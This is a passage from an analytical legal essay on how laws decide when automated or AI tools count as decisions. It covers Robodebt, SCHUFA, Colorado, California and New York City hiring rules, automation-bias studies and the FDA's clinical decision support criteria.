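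The software had no discretion in any of Dworkin's senses, because officials had chosen the formula and the program applied it to everyone. The debts still weren't instrument readings. An instrument reading needs an *agreed* procedure, and the law required Centrelink to use people's actual fortnightly earnings, which the formula didn't do. A test based only on how much the program had to decide would have missed this problem.

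Article 6(3) would have handled Robodebt better had it applied, because reclaiming benefits is on the Act's high-risk list and a program that calculates the debt plainly influences the outcome. But the Act's definition of AI is itself a kind of test of discretion, and Robodebt would probably have fallen outside it because it only carried out rules written by people.

A supporter of the test could reply that Robodebt was an unlawful policy, that a clerk with a pocket calculator would have produced the same debts, and that ordinary administrative law exists to correct such policies. It did correct this one, but slowly. Tribunal members rejected debts of this kind in 2017, but the government neither appealed nor stopped, and it did not concede in the Federal Court until November 2019 that a debt based on averaging alone was invalid. A reviewer with payslips from 100 casual workers could have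 found the fault in a week. The clerk would also have worked far more slowly than the automated system, and might have noticed that callers kept saying the same thing.

### A letter that nobody decided to send

In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered whether a computer-generated letter could be a decision. Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. In December 2014 the tax office wrote that it would accept about A$839,000, including the interest, if he paid by the end of January. He borrowed the money and paid. The office then told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest. An officer had entered some details into a template system, which produced the letter, and had not checked the wording before it went out.

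Two of the three judges ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but no official had considered cancelling the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on.

Justice Kerr dissented, pointing out that agencies increasingly use automated systems to do what officials once did, sometimes with no human thought about the individual case. He argued that the legal idea of a decision has to change with the practice. He would have looked at what the tax office did and how it appeared in the circumstances. Otherwise, an agency could send someone what looks like a decision and later disown it by pointing to what its officer had or hadn't been thinking.

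The majority's approach has some merit on these facts, since a badly worded template shouldn't necessarily cost the public a large sum, but as a general test it protects people less as agencies automate more. Automation reduces the human thought behind each letter, so fewer letters count as decisions that a court can review. An agency could weaken people's rights of challenge simply by removing its staff from the process. The AI Act avoids this result because its preamble refers to decision-making "whether human or automated", so nobody has to show that a person thought about an output before asking what the output did.

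The case also shows how discretion can disappear without anyone having used it. The template's wording was fixed, the officer didn't know there was a choice to make, and whoever wrote the template probably knew nothing about Pintarich.

Australia's Parliament had already solved part of the problem for welfare by legislating that a decision by an approved computer program counts as a decision of the head of the department. People who received Robodebt notices could therefore appeal to a tribunal without first proving that anyone at Centrelink had considered their case.

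## How far the output settles the human decision

A recruiter given a ranked list of 300 job applicants could read every CV and use the list only to check her own opinion, or she could invite the top ten without reading any CVs. The software does the same work either way, so a test of discretion treats both cases alike. But the result of a material influence test depends on how the recruiter uses the list and how much she still has to decide.

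Legislators have worded this test in several ways. The table runs roughly from the narrowest wording to the broadest.

| Wording | Where it appears | When it would cover the recruiter's list |
|---|---|---|
| Decision based "solely" on automation | EU and UK data protection law | Nobody meaningfully considers the applicants |
| Output replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | California, from 2027 | No qualified person analyses the list and is free to depart from it |
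| Output substantially assists or replaces discretion | New York City | The list outweighs every other criterion, or overrules a conclusion reached another way |
| Output materially influences the decision | Colorado, from 2027 | The list is more than a trivial factor and affects who gets invited |
| Output is a substantial factor | Colorado's 2024 law, since repealed | The list assists the decision and could alter it |
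| Technology facilitates the decision "in whole or in part" | California's 2023 proposal | The recruiter uses the list at all |

A legal test can be broader than its wording suggests. Under Colorado's 2024 definition of "substantial factor", an AI system only had to assist a decision and be capable of altering it, as Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group proposes an updated framework* points out. The term nonetheless sounds stricter than "materially influence".

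### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

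A bank could try to escape this rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every automated refusal. Guidelines that the European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 rule this out by requiring a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a case against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown their role was much more than symbolic.

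The EU's Court of Justice considered a harder problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused OQ a loan, OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

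The court disagreed. It held, in the ruling Michalsons reproduces, that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. A low score led banks to refuse loans "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

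The court therefore closed the gap by widening the meaning of "decision" without changing the meaning of "solely". A company that never deals with the applicant can now fall under Article 22, which the court read as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes.

Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the SCHUFA score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used it. If one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score and another refuses 60, the score is probably a decision at the first bank and may not be at the second, even though SCHUFA sends both the same number, calculated in the same way. SCHUFA therefore can't tell from its own software whether the score is a decision.

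### Human review as a way out

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated when there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The trigger is still narrow, but the restrictions it brings are now much lighter. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to a more permissive framework that relies on safeguards. Parliament chose not to widen the trigger, though the lighter duties could have justified extending the safeguards to decisions in which an official played some small part.

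The meaning of "meaningful" is now very important, and it could change without a new Act. Under the parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a minister may specify by regulation which cases do or do not involve meaningful human involvement. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, reported in March 2026 that the more than 30 employers it had worked with often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight.

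California's rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, spell out what the person has to do. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA approves regulations on automated decisionmaking technology* quotes the final text. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses an output to make a decision without human involvement, and human involvement requires a reviewer who:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
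- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) started with a much broader rule. According to National Law Review's *California's privacy regulator had busy November*, the agency's 2023 proposal covered any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", and a later draft covered outputs that were a "key factor". Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* warned that under the final wording, companies might claim that people monitor their systems when they do so "in name only". The agency answered similar criticism in *FSOR Appendix B*, its responses to public comments, where it argued that a reviewer who has to analyse an output must spend the time that analysis takes,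 so a token review would not satisfy the rule.

That reading of the text is reasonable, but somebody has to enforce it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated under UK law, and that data protection law may also require such review. In the terms used for oversight regimes, the same review is part of both the trigger and the duties.

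A California employer that appoints a qualified reviewer no longer has to tell applicants about its hiring tool or let them opt out of it. Applicants who don't know about the tool are unlikely to ask whether the reviewer reads anything, so a sham review is less likely to be discovered.

### Colorado's wording and dates

Colorado mostly treats human review as a duty. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lets people ask for a human to reconsider an unfavourable decision that a covered tool materially influenced, as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. People affected also get a description of the tool's role, so they at least know there is something to challenge.

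Colorado's 2024 law was due to take effect in February 2026, which was then pushed back to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI landscape*. The AI company xAI challenged the law, and in April a federal court paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the state's attorney general. On 14 May the governor signed the replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

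Under the new law, an output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor" and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the options. In law, "de minimis" ordinarily means too trivial to matter. In August the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two ways of applying the phrase. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental. Under Standard 2, any factor that is not substantial can be de minimis.

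Suppose a landlord reads a tenant-screening score, some payslips and a letter from the applicant's last landlord complaining of late rent. He gives most weight to the letter, some to the score, and refuses. Standard 1 covers the score because it had more than a trivial effect, even though the letter had a larger one. Standard 2 may not cover it, because independent information played a significantly larger role. Byte Back (2026), a law-firm blog, expects Standard 2 to make it easier for businesses to avoid the law. Standard 2 also seems hard to reconcile with the statute, since a factor can be far from decisive without being trivial.

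The attorney general nevertheless appears to prefer Standard 2. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the draft of 6 October adopts it. But the draft keeps a presumption that businesses dislike. If an output concerns the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision agrees with it, the law presumes material influence until the business shows otherwise.

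Crenshaw objects that this presumption treats correlation as causation. It applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool, which will happen more often the more accurate the tool is. The objection is logically sound, but a presumption only settles who has to produce evidence, and the business is much better placed to do that than a rejected tenant.

Deciding what evidence should be enough is harder. Under Standard 1, a record that the landlord made up his mind before he saw the score would be enough. This is strong evidence because he could not have followed a number he hadn't seen. Standard 2 depends on whether he reviewed other substantial information, understood it and had authority to decide. Meeting it shows that he could have reached an independent view, but he may still have just followed the score.

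Colorado also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. An AI system might condense a 40-page tenant file into two paragraphs that mention three late payments but not that the tenant was in hospital at the time. A landlord who reads only the summary will probably refuse the tenant. The summary contains no score or recommendation, so the exclusion may well apply, even though the choice of facts has nearly settled the decision. The exclusion spares a lot of ordinary office software, but it depends on the form of the output rather than its influence on the decision.

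### Do people use the judgment the law expects?

All these rules assume that a person who sees an output can still judge the case independently. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. In experiments outside medicine, people followed bad advice closely in some settings and barely reacted to advice in others.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people online to choose among applicants for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers matched the qualified candidates so that they differed mainly in race. Participants who had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. Even some who thought the recommendations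 were poor followed them.

Those participants were not professional recruiters. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) report an experiment on 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

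The quality of the tool also affects how hard people work. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters each assess 44 applications using algorithms of varying quality. Recruiters with a better algorithm made less accurate assessments than those with a worse one, apparently because they left more of the work to it. A regulator that encourages makers to improve their tools may therefore also weaken the human check on them.

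Officials seem more resistant in some studies. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 members of the public and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because they were tested soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud.

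This result is weaker evidence of independence than it appears, because the researchers tested whether people defer to machines more than to human experts. Someone who follows both equally shows no automation bias by that measure, but the machine's output could still settle her decision.

Selten and colleagues (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference. Anyone who looked only at cases where an officer's decision matched the recommendation would have greatly overestimated the system's influence.

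The best evidence about judges comes from real cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2023) analysed a trial that decided at random whether a judge would see a risk score, meant to help set bail conditions, for someone who had just been arrested. Across roughly 1,900 cases, providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. This result may not hold elsewhere, but the design is right for the legal question because it compares the judge's decisions with and without the score.

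Given the experiments, lawmakers cannot safely assume that a qualified person involved in a decision made it independently, or that an output she was shown influenced her. A rule that depends on influence needs evidence about the particular workplace, which the employer usually holds.

### New York City's missing audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to the tools they use. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor compare how it treats applicants by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones.

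The law covers a tool only if its output substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making. The city's rules define this narrowly, as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including a person's. A software tool is covered if a firm gives its score a weight of 34 percent, and an interview and work experience 33 percent each. If the firm moves one point from the score to the interview, the tool is no longer covered, though almost every applicant would get the same result.

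In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents as a job applicant would. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have concluded that a recruiter's judgment outweighed the score. Some may have ignored their duties. The researchers called the problem "null compliance" because nobody outside a company can tell these explanations apart. An employer that expects an embarrassing audit also has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered.

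The New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and operators misdirected three quarters of them.

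Some of this was poor administration, which could have damaged a law with any trigger, but the choice of trigger made enforcement harder. An inspector can tell from a firm's software licences that it has a ranking tool, but to show that the ranking outweighed the interview, she needs to know how managers made their decisions, and the firm may have kept no record. The complaint system has a similar weakness, since applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know about.

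Commenters on California's rules cited New York's experience, warning that companies avoid Local Law 144 by keeping people minimally involved and that California's definition would let companies certify themselves out of coverage in the same way. The CPPA replied that a business cannot do this, because using a covered system without following the rules would be a violation. That is legally correct, but it was also correct in New York, where an employer's view of its own tool had no legal force but usually prevailed because nobody checked.

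### The same tool in different hands

A more basic objection is that a tool's influence on a decision depends on the user's habits, so nobody can know it before the tool is in use. One employer might read every CV, while another using the same software interviews whoever ranks highest. A manager who reads CVs carefully at first may stop when applications increase or support staff leave. A regulator who has to classify the product before sale would have to predict the behaviour of customers the maker may not yet know.

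One option is to judge a tool by its intended use. The EU's AI Act does this, so a tool that ranks job applicants does not leave the high-risk class merely because a recruiter approves its rankings. The maker knows the intended use before sale, and outsiders can check it against advertisements and manuals. But some careful users will bear duties they don't need, and some makers will describe their products misleadingly.

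Colorado's law applies different tests to makers and users. A maker must give its customers documentation only if it marketed, configured, contracted or sold the tool to materially influence important decisions. The user's duties depend on whether the tool actually influenced a decision. This seems sensible because each party is responsible for what it can know. The law also handles general-purpose chatbots fairly well. It excludes a chatbot if nobody intends or configures it for an important decision and its usage policy forbids such use. An employer that has the chatbot sift CVs despite the policy probably loses the exclusion because it intends that use, while the chatbot's maker may have no duties.

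Another reply is to measure how often people overrule the tool once it is in use. Companies often have this figure already, and it seems to measure independence directly. If reviewers never depart from the output, a regulator could treat the decisions as automated, regardless of the reviewers' job descriptions.

### What a 2 percent override rate shows

Suppose reviewers at a benefits agency check 10,000 of a tool's recommendations to grant or refuse a claim, and overrule 200 of them, or 2 percent. That low rate could mean that the reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the tool made few mistakes.

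Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly overrule. Then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

A single override rate cannot determine three unknown quantities. Each row below produces exactly 200 overrulings.

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overruled | Wrong final decisions |
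|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, careful reviewers | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak tool, deferential reviewers | 1,500 | 200 | 0 | 1,300 |
| Accurate tool, reviewers who overrule at random | 200 | 4 | 196 | 392 |

A minimum override rate would make matters worse. If a regulator set it at 5 percent of recommendations, the careful reviewers in the first row would have to reverse 300 correct ones to comply. Overruling a useful tool can also do harm in practice. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (*Discretion in Hiring*, 2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test and found that managers who hired against its recommendations more often ended up with workers who left sooner.

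The agency could learn much more by planting errors. If it slipped 150 recommendations it knew were wrong into the reviewers' queue, the careful reviewers would catch all 150, the deferential ones about 20, and the random ones about 3. The planted errors would have to resemble the tool's real mistakes, and the agency would have to correct any the reviewers missed before a claimant lost her benefit.

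Planted errors measure reviewers' vigilance, but Colorado's law and the SCHUFA judgment concern something slightly different, the tool's influence on the decision. Careful reviewers with an accurate tool might have reached the same decisions without it, in which case it had almost no influence despite 98 percent agreement. To measure that influence, the agency could borrow the design of the Wisconsin trial and hide the recommendation from reviewers in a random half of 1,000 cases.

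If a trial shows reviewers the tool's recommendation in 500 cases and hides it in another 500, they might disagree with it in 10 of the cases where they can see it. If they also disagree in about 10 of the hidden cases, seeing the recommendation made little difference to how often they agreed with it. If they disagree in 90 of the hidden cases, seeing it changed roughly 80 decisions in 500, and reviewers were deferring a great deal more than their 2 percent override rate revealed. An employer in Colorado could run the same trial to rebut the presumption of material influence, although it would first have to use the tool on real applicants.

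## Whether the user can check the basis of the output

A reviewer at a benefits agency may follow nearly all of a tool's recommendations because she trusts it too much. She may also do so because she has no choice, if her screen shows "refuse" and nothing to help her judge whether refusing is right. A reviewability test applies heightened scrutiny to a tool when its users can't, in practice, check its output.

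Reviewability is different from opacity, which is the inability to tell why a system produced a particular output. A stroke score that adds up a few published items is transparent, but a doctor whose patient is losing the ability to speak may have no time to check it. Conversely, a neural network might warn that a patient is allergic to penicillin and link to the nurse's note about the reaction. Nobody can fully explain how the network picked that note out of 400 pages, but the doctor can check the warning in seconds by reading the note.

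In 2016, the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, as when the credit agency SCHUFA refused to disclose the weights behind its scores. The second is lack of expertise. The drivers who challenged New Jersey's breath-testing machine won access to its source code, but they needed software engineers to make sense of it. The third is the way the model works, as with the neural network that found the nurse's note.

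A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, and a party can hire an expert, but neither does much to explain how the model works. That is why the draft of Rule 707 treats systems that nobody can explain with caution. Even a full technical explanation may not help the user. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, distinguishes technical transparency from the gap between what a system communicates and what clinicians find meaningful.

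### The American exclusion for clinical software

The most developed legal test of reviewability is in American device law. Clinical decision support software helps people make decisions about patients, for example by warning of drug interactions or suggesting diagnoses. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some of this software out of the definition of a medical device. As the FDA explains, a program qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

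1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as heart-monitor leads.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
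4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

The fourth criterion, reviewability, depends on what the maker intends, so the maker can apply it before sale without knowing how careful any particular doctor will be.

The third criterion deals only roughly with lack of expertise, because it covers health professionals and nobody else. A program that gives the same advice to patients or their carers remains a device. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has raised a similar concern that generative AI functions used by patients may need tighter controls, because people with little medical knowledge are worse at recognising errors.

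The exclusion relies on doctors to check each recommendation instead of having the FDA review the product. A maker that believes its program meets all four criteria can sell it without telling the agency, whereas the maker of an exempt hiring tool in the EU must at least register it. If the maker is wrong about what doctors can check, the program may reach patients without independent review.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

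The FDA's guidance on the four criteria is not binding, but makers can use it to judge when the agency is likely to object. The agency replaced its 2022 version on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new text on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program otherwise qualifies |
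| Risk score for a disease | Fails the third criterion | No general rule, and the FDA leaves several examples alone |
| Time-critical decision | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth, and in many examples "3 or 4" |
| Description of the method | Summary of the logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, in detail that suits the user |

In 2022 the FDA reasoned that doctors are more likely to accept a program's answer without considering other information when they see one answer rather than a list. But this meant that even when a patient's symptoms and history pointed to one antibiotic, the maker had an incentive to list two worse ones underneath, because doing so could help keep its program outside device regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the old policy as hard to reconcile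 with good clinical practice, largely for this reason.

The FDA still reads the statute as making a program with a single output a device, but it chooses not to enforce the rules against it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that makers get the same result as if the FDA had changed its reading, except that the FDA can withdraw this leniency at any time.

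Covington notes that the agency also left "clinically appropriate" undefined. This is awkward because the program itself often determines how many options are appropriate. If it wrongly rules out a second diagnosis, the doctor sees one recommendation and no sign of an alternative. A list would sometimes have shown her the right answer in second place.

Time-critical software fails the fourth criterion because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. So is a program that applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke patient and indicates whether to start a drug. The FDA's objection is to the lack of time rather than to opacity, since that score might be simple enough to work out by hand.

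The lawyer Brad Thompson objected in 2022 that this exclusion adds to the statute, according to BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent*. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute.

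Thompson's objection is stronger against the third criterion, which contains nothing about time, than against the fourth, because software can hardly enable a doctor to review something she has no time to review. Cooley's complaint about the evidence is fair, although newer experiments have found heavy over-reliance among doctors even without an emergency. A more practical problem is that the FDA has never defined how urgent a decision must be for the software to count as a device. Cooley infers from the examples that software is a device if it calls for a response within 24 hours.

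### What the doctor has to be told

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers give doctors four kinds of information:

- the program's purpose, and the users and patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the maker developed and tested the algorithm, including the data it used and the results of validation studies;
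- with each output, the relevant facts about the patient, including any data that are missing or unexpected.

In two of the agency's examples, this information determines whether a program is a device. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is not a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that most closely match her patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device. Its maker could apparently take it out of device regulation without changing the ranking, by adding the reports, the matches and the drugs' warnings.

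A third program recommends follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It is a device for three reasons. The maker does not adequately disclose which information the program takes from the patient's record. Doctors can't tell whether the test data were independent of the training data, or whether the patients in the data resembled their own. They also can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

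Makers found the 2022 disclosure list very hard to satisfy, especially if they wanted to protect trade secrets. Gonzalez and Newberger read the 2026 text as asking for less detail. The FDA now wants makers to avoid information overload by putting the facts most relevant to the decision first. This makes sense for busy doctors, who are more likely to read a short document than a long one, but it also lets the maker choose which facts they see first.

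The FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" among the general approaches a maker might describe, but it does not explain how AI products could meet the criteria. Its idea of a "basis" combines reasons for the individual output with evidence that the program is generally accurate. The maker of a neural network can usually describe the program's purpose, inputs, training data and test results, but will have more trouble showing which variables drove a particular recommendation. The mammogram program failed partly because it did not show this.

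### One heart-risk score in three versions

The FDA also gives the example of a program that predicts cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, for a doctor to consider, and describes two variations of it.

| Inputs | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, smoking history, blood pressure, BNP blood test | Future events | Left alone |
| The same | An event within 24 hours | FDA oversight |
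| The same, plus genetic variants without established relevance | Future events | FDA oversight |

BNP is a hormone that the heart releases under strain. Under the 2022 policy, the first version would have failed because it was a risk score. The FDA now chooses not to enforce the rules against it.

A doctor can only partly review the output of this first version. Suppose it gives a patient an 18 percent risk over ten years. If the screen lists him as a smoker and she knows he quit long ago, she can correct the entry. She can also see that his blood pressure would raise his risk. But she can't tell from the inputs whether the risk is 18 percent or 9 percent, and if she prescribes a drug to anyone above 10 percent, that difference determines whether he gets it. Only testing the score against patient outcomes can support the number. If it is accurate, about 180 of 1,000 similar patients who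 scored 18 percent should have had an event within ten years.

The second version may use the same inputs and much the same arithmetic, but a doctor who learns that her patient might have a heart attack by tomorrow has to act at once. Gonzalez and Newberger object that the FDA does not say where the line falls between 24 hours and the indefinite future, so the maker of a program that predicts events within a week has to guess which side it is on.

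The other examples suggest that the test is how soon the doctor must act. The FDA does not regulate a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, because doctors use it to plan the operation. But it does regulate one that uses daily heart rate, blood pressure and similar measurements to predict when someone with heart failure will need hospital care. By that reasoning, even a prediction about the next month could be time-critical if treatment has to begin today.

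In the third version, the doctor can't check the genetic part of the score because no guideline or accepted study covers what those variants mean for the heart. By contrast, a program that uses an established genetic finding can remain outside device regulation. For example, it can suggest more frequent mammograms based on a recorded BRCA1 result, which shows whether a woman carries a well-known risk gene for breast cancer. Because the FDA prefers well-understood sources, a program faces more scrutiny the more it relies on something medicine has not yet established. That seems right for patients, though it puts the most original software at a disadvantage.

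### Why software that reads images and signals is always a device

A program that analyses a medical image or signal for a medical purpose fails the first criterion, even if a doctor could easily check its output. The FDA's examples include software that converts a chemical test's electrical response into a potassium level, and software that draws a heart trace from electrodes on the chest. Both produce instrument readings, so it may seem perverse to regulate them but not a program that recommends an antibiotic.

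The FDA notes that it has regulated such products for many years, and device law was never only about judgment, since even a thermometer is a device. A better reason to regulate them is that a doctor can't check a potassium level by looking at a voltage, yet she may give or withhold a drug based on that level. People can safely treat the level as a plain fact only if somebody has made sure that the analyser works. Once a lawfully marketed device has produced the result, the FDA counts it as medical information, which unregulated software may use. The program that recommends a treatment therefore starts from numbers that regulated devices have supplied.

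This reasoning is weaker for images, because a radiologist can look at the scan herself. Suppose two programs draft the same report, including a proposed diagnosis, one from the radiologist's written findings and the other from the scan. The FDA leaves the first alone, provided that it relies on accepted sources and she reviews the draft, but it treats the second as a device. She must examine the scan to write the findings that the first program needs. With the second, she could examine the scan after the report is drafted, but she might sign the report without doing so.

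The boundary between a signal and a piece of medical information is also uncertain. One glucose result from a laboratory is information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum. In 2026 it added that vital signs taken at separate appointments generally don't make a pattern, but five successive intervals between heartbeats do. A maker could perhaps avoid device regulation by using fewer readings, which might well make its program less accurate.

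### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

The fourth criterion assumes that a doctor who can see the basis of a recommendation will use her own judgment. Experiments can test this assumption if they include some incorrect advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, so a doctor who ignores all the software's advice also fails to rely on it appropriately.

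*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment. In it, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician assessed some patients alone and others with predictions from an AI model. Half of these predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

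| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy alone |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Some of the explanations showed that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They should have revealed the bias, but clinicians regained only about two of the 11 lost points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are also compatible with a benefit of seven points, so the result doesn't prove that explanations are useless. American law would treat this program as a device either way, because it reads X-rays.

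Even users who can see the whole basis of an output may not catch its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the full image in front of them, after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures probably don't carry over directly to ordinary practice.

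Cited sources are closer to what the FDA recommends than highlighted X-rays are. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answers, judged whether the sources supported them, and could revise their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

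When CORA was right and physicians had been wrong, they switched to its answer 77 percent of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34 percent of the time if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought a citation supported CORA's answer. These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so physicians who already leaned towards CORA's answer may have been readier to find support for it.

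The physicians' behaviour was also more reasonable than the last figure suggests. In 144 cases, a physician saw a supporting citation and either she or CORA was right, but not both. CORA was right in 121 of them. The physicians gained 93 correct answers by switching to CORA's answer and lost 15. If they had switched every time, they would have gained 121 and lost 23, so complete deference would have produced more correct answers than their own review did, but it would have left nobody to catch CORA's mistakes.

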